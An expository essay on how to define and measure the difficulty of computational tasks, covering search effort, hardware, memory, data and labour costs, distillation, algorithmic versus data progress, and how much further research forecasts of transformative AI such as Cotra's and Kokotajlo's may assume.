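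Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the bounds that rested on ETH may still hold now that ETH is false, although they have lost their support. In a draft from about two years earlier, Gasarch's first reason for believing the 3SUM assumption was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm. Those failures are evidence about the contents of K(t), so a lower bound that depends on such an assumption partly reflects what people have not yet found.

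The fourth assumption on Gasarch's list, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables so that each value of one allows exactly one value of the other. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish games in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from games in which almost none can. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean.

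The result matters for people who would settle for an approximate answer. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that for many optimisation problems it is now known to be NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard technique that solves an easier, continuous version of the problem. In Max Cut, for example, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A polynomial-time algorithm from the 1990s uses this technique to guarantee about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. Guaranteeing 88 per cent on every network is NP-hard. A tiny change in the success threshold therefore moves the task from P to a class of problems that no polynomial-time method can solve if P ≠ NP. On a particular network, an ordinary program may still find a division very close to the best.

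### Difficulty as search effort

Charging for the work of finding a program leads to a different measure. In the 1970s Leonid Levin described a universal search that solves any problem whose solutions a computer can check. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of L bits a fraction 2^(−L) of the total time. It checks each output and stops at the first correct one. A program that is L bits long and needs S steps therefore finishes after the search has done about 2^L × S steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is

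search effort = L + log₂ S

One extra bit of program counts as much as a doubling of the running time.

Alpcan and colleagues use this sum to measure the difficulty of a single optimisation problem, and they require the program to print a proof that its answer is right. "Print 1" then fails because it gives no proof, and if a program contains a ready-made answer and proof, every bit of both adds to its score. They note that it makes little difference to the score whether the knowledge is in the program or comes from the search. For example, a short program that searches 2^40 possibilities scores about the same as a program with a typical 40-bit answer written into it.

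Hernández-Orallo applies the sum L + log₂ S to whole tasks, defining a task's difficulty as the smallest value of the sum among all programs whose expected score is within a chosen tolerance of perfect. In one of his examples, taken from animal tests, the task is to pick the panel with fewer dots. The dots vary in size, so the darker panel doesn't always have more of them. A program can still often choose correctly without counting, by sampling random points on each panel and picking the one where fewer points land on a dot. It is right 85 per cent of the time with 50 points per panel and 75 per cent with 10. Many animal studies count 80 per cent as success, so 50 points are enough by that standard.

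Search effort and D(T, t) can rank the same two methods differently. Suppose two programs do the same task, and each step of either program costs as much as one FLOP at the October 2026 rental price.

| | Short program | Long program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 bits | 80 bits |
| Steps per run | 2^20 (about a million) | 2^10 (about a thousand) |
| Search effort | 70 | 90 |
| Steps to find it blindly | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
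| Cost of finding it blindly | $2,300 | $2.4 billion |

The task's search effort is 70, because the short program is easier to find. Once people know both programs, D(T, t) is the cost of running the long one, a tiny fraction of a cent. The long program is about a thousand times cheaper to run, but someone who had to find it by blind search would need to run it about 10²¹ times to recover the cost of the search.

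The example also shows why complexity theorists can ignore what people know. Levin's search is a known method, and apart from the time spent on checking, it is slower than the fastest program by only a constant factor, 2^L, so its growth rate is already about as good as possible. For the long program in the table, the constant is 2^80.

D(T, t) does not count the effort of discovering a method, and it is undefined for a task that no known method can do. Search effort is defined whenever a solution exists, but the only general way to measure it for an unsolved task is to carry out the search. The two measures overlap for neural networks, because training is a search for a program. If D includes training compute, it counts the computer's part of that search but not the work of the people who devised the training method.

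### Why blind search is a poor model of research

Levin's search gets no information from a wrong answer except that it is wrong, whereas each error in training a neural network also indicates how to change the parameters. Training a ten-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 2^76 FLOP. At 16 bits per parameter, the finished model is 160 billion bits long, so a blind search would have about 2^(160 billion) candidates of that length to try. Much shorter programs might do equally well. But if such a program needed as much computation per token as the model, blind search could find it with the computation used for training only if it were at most about 42 bits long, or about five characters of text.

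Research on algorithms isn't a blind search either. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with 14 million output tokens, or roughly ten million words, and no human input. Even if the algorithm could be written in 1,000 bits, a blind search would face about 10³⁰¹ candidates. The 14 million figure comes from a success, however, and failures are common. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems behind its October release.

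Hernández-Orallo recognises the limits of blind search. If a task is to reproduce the same long text every time, and the correct text is shown after each attempt, a program that copies that text beats any search that ignores earlier attempts. Researchers also build on earlier findings. Anthropic's paper, for example, cites 92 earlier works.

The length of a program also depends on what its author can already use. Somebody with mergesort in a software library can call it with one short instruction, while von Neumann had to work out every step. Finding the next method therefore takes less effort as K(t) grows, so a realistic measure of search effort must specify a date, just as D(T, t) does.

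## Which resources the cost must include

The formula for D(T, t) adds up the cost of every resource counted, but it doesn't specify which resources to count. A resource should be included if leaving it out can make the wrong method appear to have the lowest cost.

### Arithmetic and memory

A FLOP count is a good guide to cost when a chip spends nearly all its time on arithmetic, but often it doesn't. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one beside the arithmetic units, and it must move numbers into the fast memory before it can calculate with them. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the main memory on Nvidia's A100 chip runs at 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second and the fast memory at about 19.

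FlashAttention is a way of computing attention, the step in which a language model compares every token of a text with the others. The standard method writes the whole table of comparisons to main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory, and keeps running totals from which it assembles exactly the same answer. During training it calculates the blocks a second time instead of storing them, which adds arithmetic but saves memory traffic. Dao and colleagues measured both methods on one A100:

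| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Running time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention uses 13 per cent more FLOP than the standard method, yet it runs 5.7 times faster. The standard method moves 40.3 gigabytes of data, which takes 20 milliseconds even at 2 terabytes a second, about half of its running time. This test suits FlashAttention well, and the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives a more usual speed-up of two to three times. Such mismatches between FLOP and running time are likely to become more common. According to *FlashAttention on a Napkin* (2024), the arithmetic speed of chips has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold over the same interval.

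The amount of memory matters as well as its speed. Breaking elliptic curve cryptography means working out how many times someone applied a known operation, which is called a discrete logarithm problem. If there are n possible answers, Daniel Shanks's method and John Pollard's "rho" method both take roughly √n steps, but Shanks's method also stores about √n intermediate results, while Pollard's stores only a handful. Wiener (2003), in *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks*, calculates that the cost of Shanks's method grows as n^(2/3) when memory and wiring are included. Ignoring constant factors, both methods need 2⁶⁰ steps for n = 2¹²⁰, but Shanks's costs 2⁸⁰, about a million times more.

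### Hardware held for a length of time

Wiener's "full cost" is the number of hardware components multiplied by the time the job occupies them. Idle memory counts too, because no other job can use it meanwhile. Suppose a job needs a million steps and a million units of memory. One processor takes a million time units, so the full cost is about 10¹². A thousand processors sharing the same memory can finish in a thousand time units, so the full cost is about 10⁹. The full cost falls by a factor of a thousand even though the number of steps stays the same.

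Many cryptographers now measure the difficulty of an attack by the combined hardware and time it requires. *An Economic Model for Quantum Key-Recovery Attacks against Ideal Ciphers* (2020) notes that quantum methods of finding hash collisions are less efficient than ordinary circuits by this measure, although they need fewer steps.

The price of the hardware alone is also misleading. *Hardware Implementation of Algorithm for Cryptanalysis* (2013) lists several machines for breaking DES. A 1977 design would have cost $20 million and found a key in 12 hours, while a machine built in 2006 for under $10,000 took just under a week on average. The purchase price fell 2,000-fold, but the later machine was up to 14 times slower, so the dollar-hours per key (price multiplied by time) fell only about 140-fold.

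Deadlines change the cost of a job even when the method stays the same. Kleinjung, Lenstra and colleagues (2012), in *Using the Cloud to Determine Key Strengths*, priced very large code-breaking jobs on Amazon's rental service. Work equal to one year on a typical 2007 processor cost about $115 if the whole job could take three years, $170 if it had to finish within a year, and $290 if the customer wanted it as soon as possible.

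Past a certain point, spending more money does not make a job faster. Training a neural network must happen partly in sequence, because each batch of examples needs the parameters that the previous batch produced, and each layer needs the output of the layer before it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled a three-month training run on H100-era hardware. In their model, hardware utilisation starts to fall above about 10²⁸ FLOP, some 20 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Special high-bandwidth connections between chips would raise that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. At about 10³¹ FLOP, delays in passing signals make the run infeasible. Larger batches, or networks with fewer and wider layers, could move these limits if training still works well with them.

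A task might be done either by one training run of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP or by ten separate smaller models together, each needing 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The single run takes half the arithmetic, but on Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions only the ten smaller ones could finish in three months. The definition of T should therefore include a deadline.

### Energy, data, failed runs and labour

Energy rarely decides which way of training a large model is cheapest. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and found that energy made up 2 to 6 per cent. Energy matters more on cheap, old hardware. Suppose two second-hand chips at $100 each do the work of one new chip at $300, and every chip draws 300 watts. The old pair costs $100 less to buy, but a year of continuous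 running at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour adds $526 for the pair and $263 for the new chip, bringing the totals to $726 and $563.

OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on training data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Suppose a better dataset cuts a training run from 10²⁴ FLOP to a twelfth of that, which saves about $1.7 million at the October 2026 rental price. If experts charged $5 million to write the dataset and nobody uses it again, the run with less compute costs more overall.

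Failed and exploratory runs often use more compute than the run that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the share was 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest of the money also pays for basic research and for models that the company never releases, so the cost of developing one model can't be estimated by multiplying the cost of its final run by ten. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the total compute for a single model is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run.

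D excludes the exploration needed to discover a method, but includes restarts after crashes and the test runs every user needs to adjust the method. A recipe that trains reliably can therefore need less total compute than one that uses half as much per run but fails three times out of four.

The same division applies to labour. The work of finding a method falls under the question of how much research the definition may assume, but someone must also be paid to carry the method out. In Cottier and colleagues' four cases, research and engineering staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development cost, including equity. They put the median cost of one such employee at $330,000 a year. At that rate, an engineer who spends a year making a program use 10 per cent less compute saves money only if the compute bill would otherwise exceed $3.3 million. FlashAttention went through three hand-derived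 versions over three years before it made full use of Nvidia's Hopper chips.

### Models that teach other models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student learns the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all the possible next tokens, which carry more information than the one token that actually follows. Epoch AI says that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Training both models therefore took 103 per cent of the teacher's compute.

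Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation saves compute. If the teacher already exists, or will have other uses, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of compute that grows with the size of the student. If the developer must train a teacher for the sake of one student, ordinary training is cheaper. In general, if the teacher costs A, ordinary training costs B per small model, and distillation costs C per small model (including the cost of running the teacher), then distillation is cheaper for k models when

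k × (B − C) > A

With A = $10 million, B = $1 million and C = $200,000, the teacher pays for itself at the thirteenth student.

Whether an existing teacher is free depends on who wants to use it. The technique of distillation is knowledge and belongs in K(t), but a teacher is more like a machine that somebody built and owns. If the owner has published the teacher's parameters, anyone can download it and pay only to run it. The owner of a private model has already paid to train it, but an outsider has to buy its outputs, if the owner allows it. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for distillation.

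A prediction of when an actor can afford a task should therefore include the price that actor would pay for access to the teacher at that date. A study of how much methods have improved should include a share of the teacher's training compute. Otherwise, if one company's very large training run reduces the compute everyone else needs, the study would count that reduction as an improvement in methods. Existing teachers help less with tasks nobody has done, because a teacher that already met the threshold would be the first solution. A weaker teacher may still help, since Busbridge and colleagues found that students sometimes outperform their teachers.

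### FLOP or money

A FLOP count doesn't depend on market prices, but it omits memory traffic, as the attention example shows, and it counts a FLOP the same whether the chip is busy or mostly waiting. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for ordinary training and considerably less for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task. A FLOP of reinforcement learning can therefore cost several times as much as a FLOP of ordinary training on the same chip.

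Money puts all the resources on one scale, but the same training run can be priced in several defensible ways. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. Counting only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus energy, gives $40 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are on average about twice as high as those from this second method, partly because they include the seller's profit. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) reports that the price of a given chip had typically fluctuated by a factor of about 1.5 since 2019. A new competitor to Nvidia could change the price further.

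Kleinjung and colleagues nevertheless preferred rental prices for comparing attacks. To stay in business, a cloud company must charge enough to cover buying, maintaining, powering and replacing its machines, so its price includes costs that researchers often forget, such as cooling. The rental price is a suitable measure for a customer who is small relative to the market. Kleinjung and colleagues acknowledge that renting enough machines to break a strong cipher might drive the price up, but they assume it does not.

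Forecasts of whether a task will be affordable must express its difficulty in money, because budgets are in money, and must use the same accounting for both. A company with $100 million could have covered the $40 million of hardware wear and energy for GPT-4, but it could not have bought the machines, so it would have needed to find someone willing to rent them out. To measure progress in methods, it is better to list the physical quantities (FLOP, memory, chip-hours) and keep prices separate, so that readers can apply new prices later.

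### One-off costs and costs per use

Some costs arise once and others every time somebody uses the result:

total cost = development + training + number of uses × inference cost per use

Development costs include staff, data, and the test runs the method requires. Suppose a company wants to translate contracts to a fixed standard and has three methods. Method A uses a large existing model that reasons at length about each contract, method B trains a medium-sized model, and method C trains a small model for much longer on better data. The figures are invented.

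| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Training | none | $400,000 | $9 million |
| Inference per contract | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Total for 1,000 contracts | **$11,000** | $500,100 | $10 million |
| Total for 1 million contracts | $1.01 million | **$600,000** | $10.01 million |
| Total for 1 billion contracts | $1 billion | $100.5 million | **$20 million** |

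A is cheapest up to about 544,000 contracts, B from there to about 106 million, and C beyond that. So "translating contracts" has no single difficulty unless T specifies the number of contracts.

Companies divide their compute spending very differently. In Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million on research and development compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year. The Anthropic figures rely on press reports.

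Developers can shift compute between training and inference. To save on training, they can let a weaker model reason for longer or make more attempts. At 5 cents an attempt, a model that succeeds one time in ten solves a problem for 50 cents on average, if a program can check the answers. Someone with a few thousand problems may well prefer that to paying for a better model.

To save compute on inference, developers train a smaller model on more text. As a rule of thumb, a fixed training budget produces the best model when it is spent on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters should train on two trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a model with 25 billion parameters performs equally well after training on 16 trillion tokens. Its training takes twice as much compute, but each token it generates takes 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP instead of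 2 × 10¹¹. The smaller model therefore uses less compute in total if it generates more than eight trillion tokens. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, leading developers use up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the rule suggests, for this reason. These models would look wasteful if only training compute were counted.

### Better chips or better methods?

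Engineers often improve hardware and methods together, so dividing a fall in cost between the two is harder than adding up the cost. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result about fourfold a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that much of that reduction is double counting.

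In his first example, a company trains at 60 per cent utilisation, then buys more chips. Connecting them all causes delays, and utilisation drops to 40 per cent until the engineers rewrite the software and bring it back to 60. They might reasonably call this a 1.5-fold improvement. If the company went from 10,000 chips to 20,000, its useful capacity doubled, from the equivalent of 6,000 fully used chips to 12,000. An analyst who multiplies the twofold increase in chips by the 1.5-fold improvement in software would wrongly record a threefold gain.

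In his second example, a new chip can calculate quickly with shorter, less precise numbers. Engineers adapt the training method so that the lost precision does little harm, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. Neither the new chip nor the new method lowers costs without the other, so the split between knowledge and prices in the definition of D depends entirely on the order in which one changes them. The whole saving is attributed to whichever changes second, the method or the hardware. Either order is acceptable, provided the factor of 1.3 is counted only once.

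Byrnes adds that such gains cannot continue at a steady exponential rate for many years, because utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent and a number cannot have fewer than one bit. He accepts that tuning a carelessly written first program for fixed hardware might make it 20 times faster.

In reply to the post, one reader listed published utilisation figures for large training runs of 30 per cent in 2019, 46 per cent in 2022, between 38 and 55 per cent in 2024 and 39 per cent in 2025. The reader meant these as an objection to an earlier version of the post, but they are consistent with engineers working hard just to keep utilisation roughly constant. Another reader pointed out that each new chip needs its own round of optimisation, so the two kinds of progress may be impossible to separate. A third objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, whereas Byrnes had treated it as implying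 at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years. Byrnes accepted the correction to his wording but doubted that progress had been much slower in 2020, when easy improvements were more plentiful.

The double-counting argument is arithmetically sound, but as Byrnes admits, we can only guess whether it explains Amodei's figure, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what the company counted.

### Better data under the name of better algorithms

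Forecasters often split AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers whatever compute can't explain. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that this remainder comes largely from better training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the improvement to a larger dataset that is much closer to the skills people test. To compare the effects of design and data, he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with equal compute, and he expected data to matter more.

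*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports such an experiment, which combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. This supports Millidge, at least for small models. The largest runs used about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute, and the article gives reasons the result may not hold for large models: they can absorb poor text with less harm, and many of the newer recipes were designed to keep big training runs from failing.

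One reader noted that a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues explained all but a factor of three of an earlier estimate of algorithmic progress without mentioning data. This may not show that data matters little, because both the paper and the estimate measured progress by how well models predict a fixed body of text. Better training data may improve that score only slightly while greatly improving performance on useful tasks. A co-author replied that the paper made no claim about what accounts for the remaining factor of three, or about capabilities in general.

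Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Epoch AI defines software progress to include better data, and one of Byrnes's critics argued that synthetic data is an algorithmic gain because better algorithms produce it. For D, the useful distinction is between methods and purchased inputs. A program that filters web pages for quality is a method, and anyone who knows it can run it again for the cost of the compute. If a company pays doctors to write ten thousand answers, those answers are a purchased input, and a rival that knows exactly how the company used them still has to pay for its own.

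Training on data chosen to resemble a test also lowers the cost of passing that test more than it lowers the cost of the work the test represents. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure internet forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests models on. The whole saving counts as a fall in difficulty if T is a benchmark score, but only the part that carries over to the underlying work counts if T is that work.

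## How much further research the definition may assume

Even with a complete list of resources, a task that nobody knows how to do is infinitely difficult if K(t) includes only finished methods. By this standard, building transformative AI was infinitely difficult in 2020, but so was writing any slightly better translation program that a competent team could have finished in three months. To tell these two cases apart, a forecaster has to allow for some research before measuring the resources the method needs.

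Let E stand for that hypothetical research effort, and let K(t, E) be the set of methods that people could carry out if they started from what they knew at t and first did research E. Then

D(T, t, E) = the lowest cost of doing T, at the prices of date t, over all methods in K(t, E)

When E is zero, the result is D(T, t). Raising E can lower the result but never increase it, because extra research only adds methods to the set. In the invented example of the sound archive, researchers find method B in Year 4 and method C in Year 8. The difficulty in Year 0 is $400 million with no further research, $100 million with the four years of research that lead to B, and $40 million with the eight years that lead to C. Prices stay at their Year 0 level because E covers only what people would learn.

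Nobody can know in advance what research will find, so it is better to treat D(T, t, E) as a median. It is the lowest cost c for which research E would have at least an even chance of producing a method that costs c or less.

If E is unlimited, researchers could find a SHA-1 collision themselves, after which the cheapest "method" is to print it. They could also train a transformative model during the research phase and then do the task by copying a file. To prevent this, D has to include the cost of any result that the method takes from the research, such as a trained network or a table of precomputed values. D(T, t, E) for unlimited E is then the cost of the best method that anyone could ever discover. That cost changes only when prices change, so it can't be used to measure algorithmic progress, and nobody can estimate it beyond a few proved lower bounds, which is why a useful E has to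 lie between the two extremes.

A full statement of E also gives the number of people, the time they have and the compute they may use for experiments, rather than only the total researcher-years. A thousand people working for a month and seven people working for twelve years both supply about 84 researcher-years, but only the seven have much time to build on each other's results.

### What "current knowledge" allows

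Cotra's condition is that developers use "only current knowledge". Speaking to Filan, she described the same quantity as the computation that training would take "today", or "if we had to do it in 2020". Epoch AI's version of the condition is that developers use 2020 architectures and algorithms. None of these phrases specifies how many researchers or years the work may take, but E can't be zero, because nobody in 2020 could have started the training run immediately. Cotra's central case is a network with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Developers would first have had to work out how to spread such a network over the available chips and what to train it on.

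The estimates assume that researchers will look for improvements. Cotra gives somewhat more weight to networks that do more arithmetic with each parameter, because networks with fewer parameters need less training data and she expects researchers to take advantage of that. She also discusses ways to give a model feedback sooner than its task naturally would. When a task's feedback takes months or years, she expects the model to run thousands of steps a second during training, since training would otherwise take too long. "Current knowledge" therefore seems to include a good deal of engineering and some redesign, but no new kind of AI.

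Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought this was not enough. He suspected that if developers scaled GPT-3's exact design to Cotra's size and trained it with the techniques of the day, its performance would level off not far above GPT-3's. In that case D(T, 2020, 0) is infinite no matter how much compute anyone has. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy doesn't expect the exact design to work either, but he considers something close to it a strong contender, given "decades more time to produce new innovations and environments". On his reading, Cotra's calculation gives a soft upper bound on the date of transformative AI, because developers will either use her compute-heavy route or find one that needs less compute. Later models don't settle the dispute, since developers changed the training methods and the data along with the scale.

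Karnofsky's answer extends E from a few years to several decades, which is reasonable for forecasting a date. If the necessary compute becomes affordable only in 2050, people only need to know how to use it by then. But the forecast also assumes, as Epoch AI explains, that better methods will halve the required compute every two to three years. Some of the research in those decades would go into making the plan work at all, so a forecaster who also counts all of it as reducing the required compute counts part of it twice.

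For the archive, suppose a forecaster in Year 0 allows four years of research, which gives method B at 100 units of compute. The forecaster then also applies the long-run trend in methods, a tenfold saving every eight years, from Year 0, which counts those four years of progress twice. The projected requirement in Year 6 is 18 units, which cost $2.2 million, within the $2.5 million budget. But the best method available in Year 6 is still B, which costs $12.5 million. If the forecaster starts the trend in Year 4, when the allowed research ends, the projection correctly gives Year 8 as the year the task becomes affordable.

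If better methods halve the required compute every two and a half years, the middle of Cotra's range, five years of research lower the difficulty fourfold. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a rate of about threefold a year, which lowers the difficulty by a factor of 243 over five years. Even this larger reduction is only 2.4 orders of magnitude, while Cotra's estimates span 22. The size of E therefore matters to her forecast less because further research reduces the compute needed than because it may make an unworkable plan work.

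### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo tries to isolate that chance with a thought experiment. In 2016, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. The deep learning boom continues for five more years as it did in reality, but with far bigger projects. The developers of GPT-3 and AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft, each use 10³⁵ FLOP for training instead of about 10²³, and ordinary academic projects use 10³² instead of about 10²⁰. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that transformative AI appears by the end of 2020 in this scenario.

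Kokotajlo wanted to make precise a disagreement that people usually state loosely, about whether one can get transformative AI "just by throwing more compute at the problem". The probability that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough can go straight into Cotra's model. Her best guess implies a probability of about 50 per cent. Kokotajlo calculates that somebody who says 80 per cent but otherwise agrees with her should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of around 2050. His own estimate is 90 per cent, but it would be 99 if he did not allow for other people's opinions and unknown difficulties.

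The answer is based on five projects that Kokotajlo thinks people could attempt with that much compute, and they need very different amounts of research. The simplest is a version of AlphaStar the size of a human brain, trained on all 30,000 games in an online shop, which would use about a tenth of the budget. Most of the work is scaling up, although some of the people he consulted worried that larger networks of this type might perform worse. Another project is a giant language model that splits jobs into parts and passes them to copies of itself. A third reruns evolution in a simulated world. Cotra estimates that this would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, so researchers would have to make it a million times more efficient to fit the budget. Kokotajlo suggests shortcuts such as starting with large-brained land animals and rewarding them with food for solving puzzles.

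The fourth project designs machines by simulating and improving thousands of variants. A reader who works in aerospace replied that he often lacks experimental data for his problems, for example on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity. If nobody knows the physics well enough to simulate it, more compute can't replace those measurements, and E would then have to include laboratories and test flights.

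The fifth project shows most clearly how a task can need little compute and still be out of reach. Researchers simulate a brain neuron by neuron, fill in the unknown details at random, let it run for a simulated year, then adjust the details and repeat. One simulated year takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, so 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough for 100,000 rounds with 100,000 brains each. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applied the same method to the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A hundred rounds with a hundred worms, each simulated for a day, take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which he estimated would cost about $3. Yet as far as he knew, nobody had produced a convincing simulation of the worm.

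Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each of the 302 neurons individually, while a human's genes must leave most of the wiring to general rules. Shah pointed out that a task a hundred times harder would still cost only $300. He expected the human version to fail because too many details were unspecified, such as how the neurons connect and how the inputs reach them, and searching all the possibilities would soon exhaust the compute. It was unclear whether anyone had tried such a search on the worm at the necessary scale, so the example is weaker evidence than it looks. It does suggest that researchers lacked knowledge rather than compute, since almost any laboratory could have paid for the compute.

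Kokotajlo considered this project the least promising of the five, though still more likely than not to work. He later listed ways the whole scenario could fail. One was that neural networks might stop improving with scale, and he thought there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance of that happening within the first six of the twelve orders of magnitude.

The 90 per cent and the 50 per cent are answers to slightly different questions. Cotra's condition holds knowledge at its 2020 level, which came from research on ordinary computers. Kokotajlo's researchers start from the knowledge of 2016 and have five years in which every experiment can be a trillion times larger. They would discover which ideas work only at enormous scale, which nobody in the real 2020 could know. A person could accept Cotra's 50 per cent for 2020's methods and still give a much higher figure for the Compute Fairy's world.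 Kokotajlo intended the scenario to help readers picture Cotra's question, and told them to ignore side effects such as people losing the incentive to make many chips work together, but there is no natural line between the effects to ignore and the effects to count.

One reviewer instead valued the post for reversing the usual question. Forecasters usually imagine a technology and ask how much compute it needs, while Kokotajlo fixes the compute and asks what people could build with it. Forecasters who ask the usual question tacitly assume that the imagined technology is a sensible use of the resources. With 10³⁵ FLOP, there may be an easier way to get the same result, or a way to get a better one with the same resources. An estimate for a single design is therefore only an upper bound on D(T, t, E), and asking the reversed question can help forecasters look for designs that need less.

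Some designs also replace research with compute. Another reader, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, thought that so much compute would be better spent on automatic searches for new architectures and learning algorithms than on bigger networks. If he was right, part of what the definition calls research would become part of the computation.

### Researchers in 2008 with today's computers

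A similar thought experiment more clearly separates the effect of better computers from that of new ideas. Suppose researchers in 2008 had received the computers of the 2020s but none of the later research. On one view, they would still have needed many years to build anything like GPT-3. They could have run each experiment faster, but they would have had to think of it, write the code and interpret the result, and that work took up more of the years after 2008 than waiting for computers did.

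Now suppose somebody in 2008 receives the full recipe for a small but usable language model with six billion parameters, but no modern computers. Training it on 400 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. A machine doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the record for a supercomputer in 2008, would need five and a half months at full speed, or fourteen at 40 per cent utilisation. This would have been expensive but affordable for a government, and engineers would probably have needed only a year or so to adapt the recipe. The same small E therefore gives a finite difficulty if K(2008) includes the recipe and an infinite one if it doesn't.

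AlexNet suggests that compute can matter more than this. It combined convolutional layers, a simple activation function and backpropagation (the standard way of calculating how the parameters should change), none of which its designers had invented. Its depth was important to its success and required a lot of computation, which GPUs supplied. If cheap GPUs had been available some years earlier, the same network might have been built earlier too. But an image classifier in 2012 needed fewer new ideas than a large language model did in 2020, and working out how to scale up an old design is itself a discovery. The value of extra compute depends on how many usable ideas already exist, so the amount of research it can replace will vary from task to task.

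### Paying for the research

Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's approach to ask how quickly AI would go from useful to dominant, allows for much less further work. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can "readily" perform a task only if the necessary engineering and changes to people's working routines would be profitable, and organisations could complete them within a year if they made it a priority.

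Davidson's E includes adaptation but not discovery, which suits his purpose of measuring what existing AI can do. If a model can draft contracts once somebody has spent four months connecting it to a law firm's files, it already performs the task under his definition, but it wouldn't if E were 0.

The profitability condition could also set a limit on larger research efforts. Suppose a known method costs C₁, and research costing R has a probability p of finding a method that costs C₂. A sensible buyer pays for the research if

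p × (C₁ − C₂) > R

With C₁ = $100 million, C₂ = $40 million and R = $5million, the research is worth buying if its chance of success is above about 8 per cent. For a task without any known method, the buyer compares C₂ with the value of having the task done. If the task is worth $1 billion and C₂ and R stay the same, a chance of slightly more than half a per cent is enough.

This rule sets E to the research that somebody would find worth funding, so E is no longer an arbitrary number of years. It also explains why a forecaster might allow three months for a translation program and decades for transformative AI. The rule includes the cost of research in the decision without adding it to D, which still measures only the cost of carrying out the method. The rule's weak point is p. Research funders routinely guess at such probabilities, but for a task that nobody has attempted, they have no record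 to check the guess against.

### What past discoveries needed

Nobody can observe E. History shows what people discovered with the effort they made, but not what they would have discovered with half or twice as much. If someone claims that a five-year project could have built a transformative model in 2020 with 10³⁵ FLOP, the absence of such a model doesn't refute them, because nobody attempted the project.

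Some parts of E leave records, however, and Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected those for compute. He listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used in pre-training, the main stage of training a language model. These were among the best open models of their time, and their developers had described them in detail. For each innovation, he added up the computation behind all the experiments reported in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

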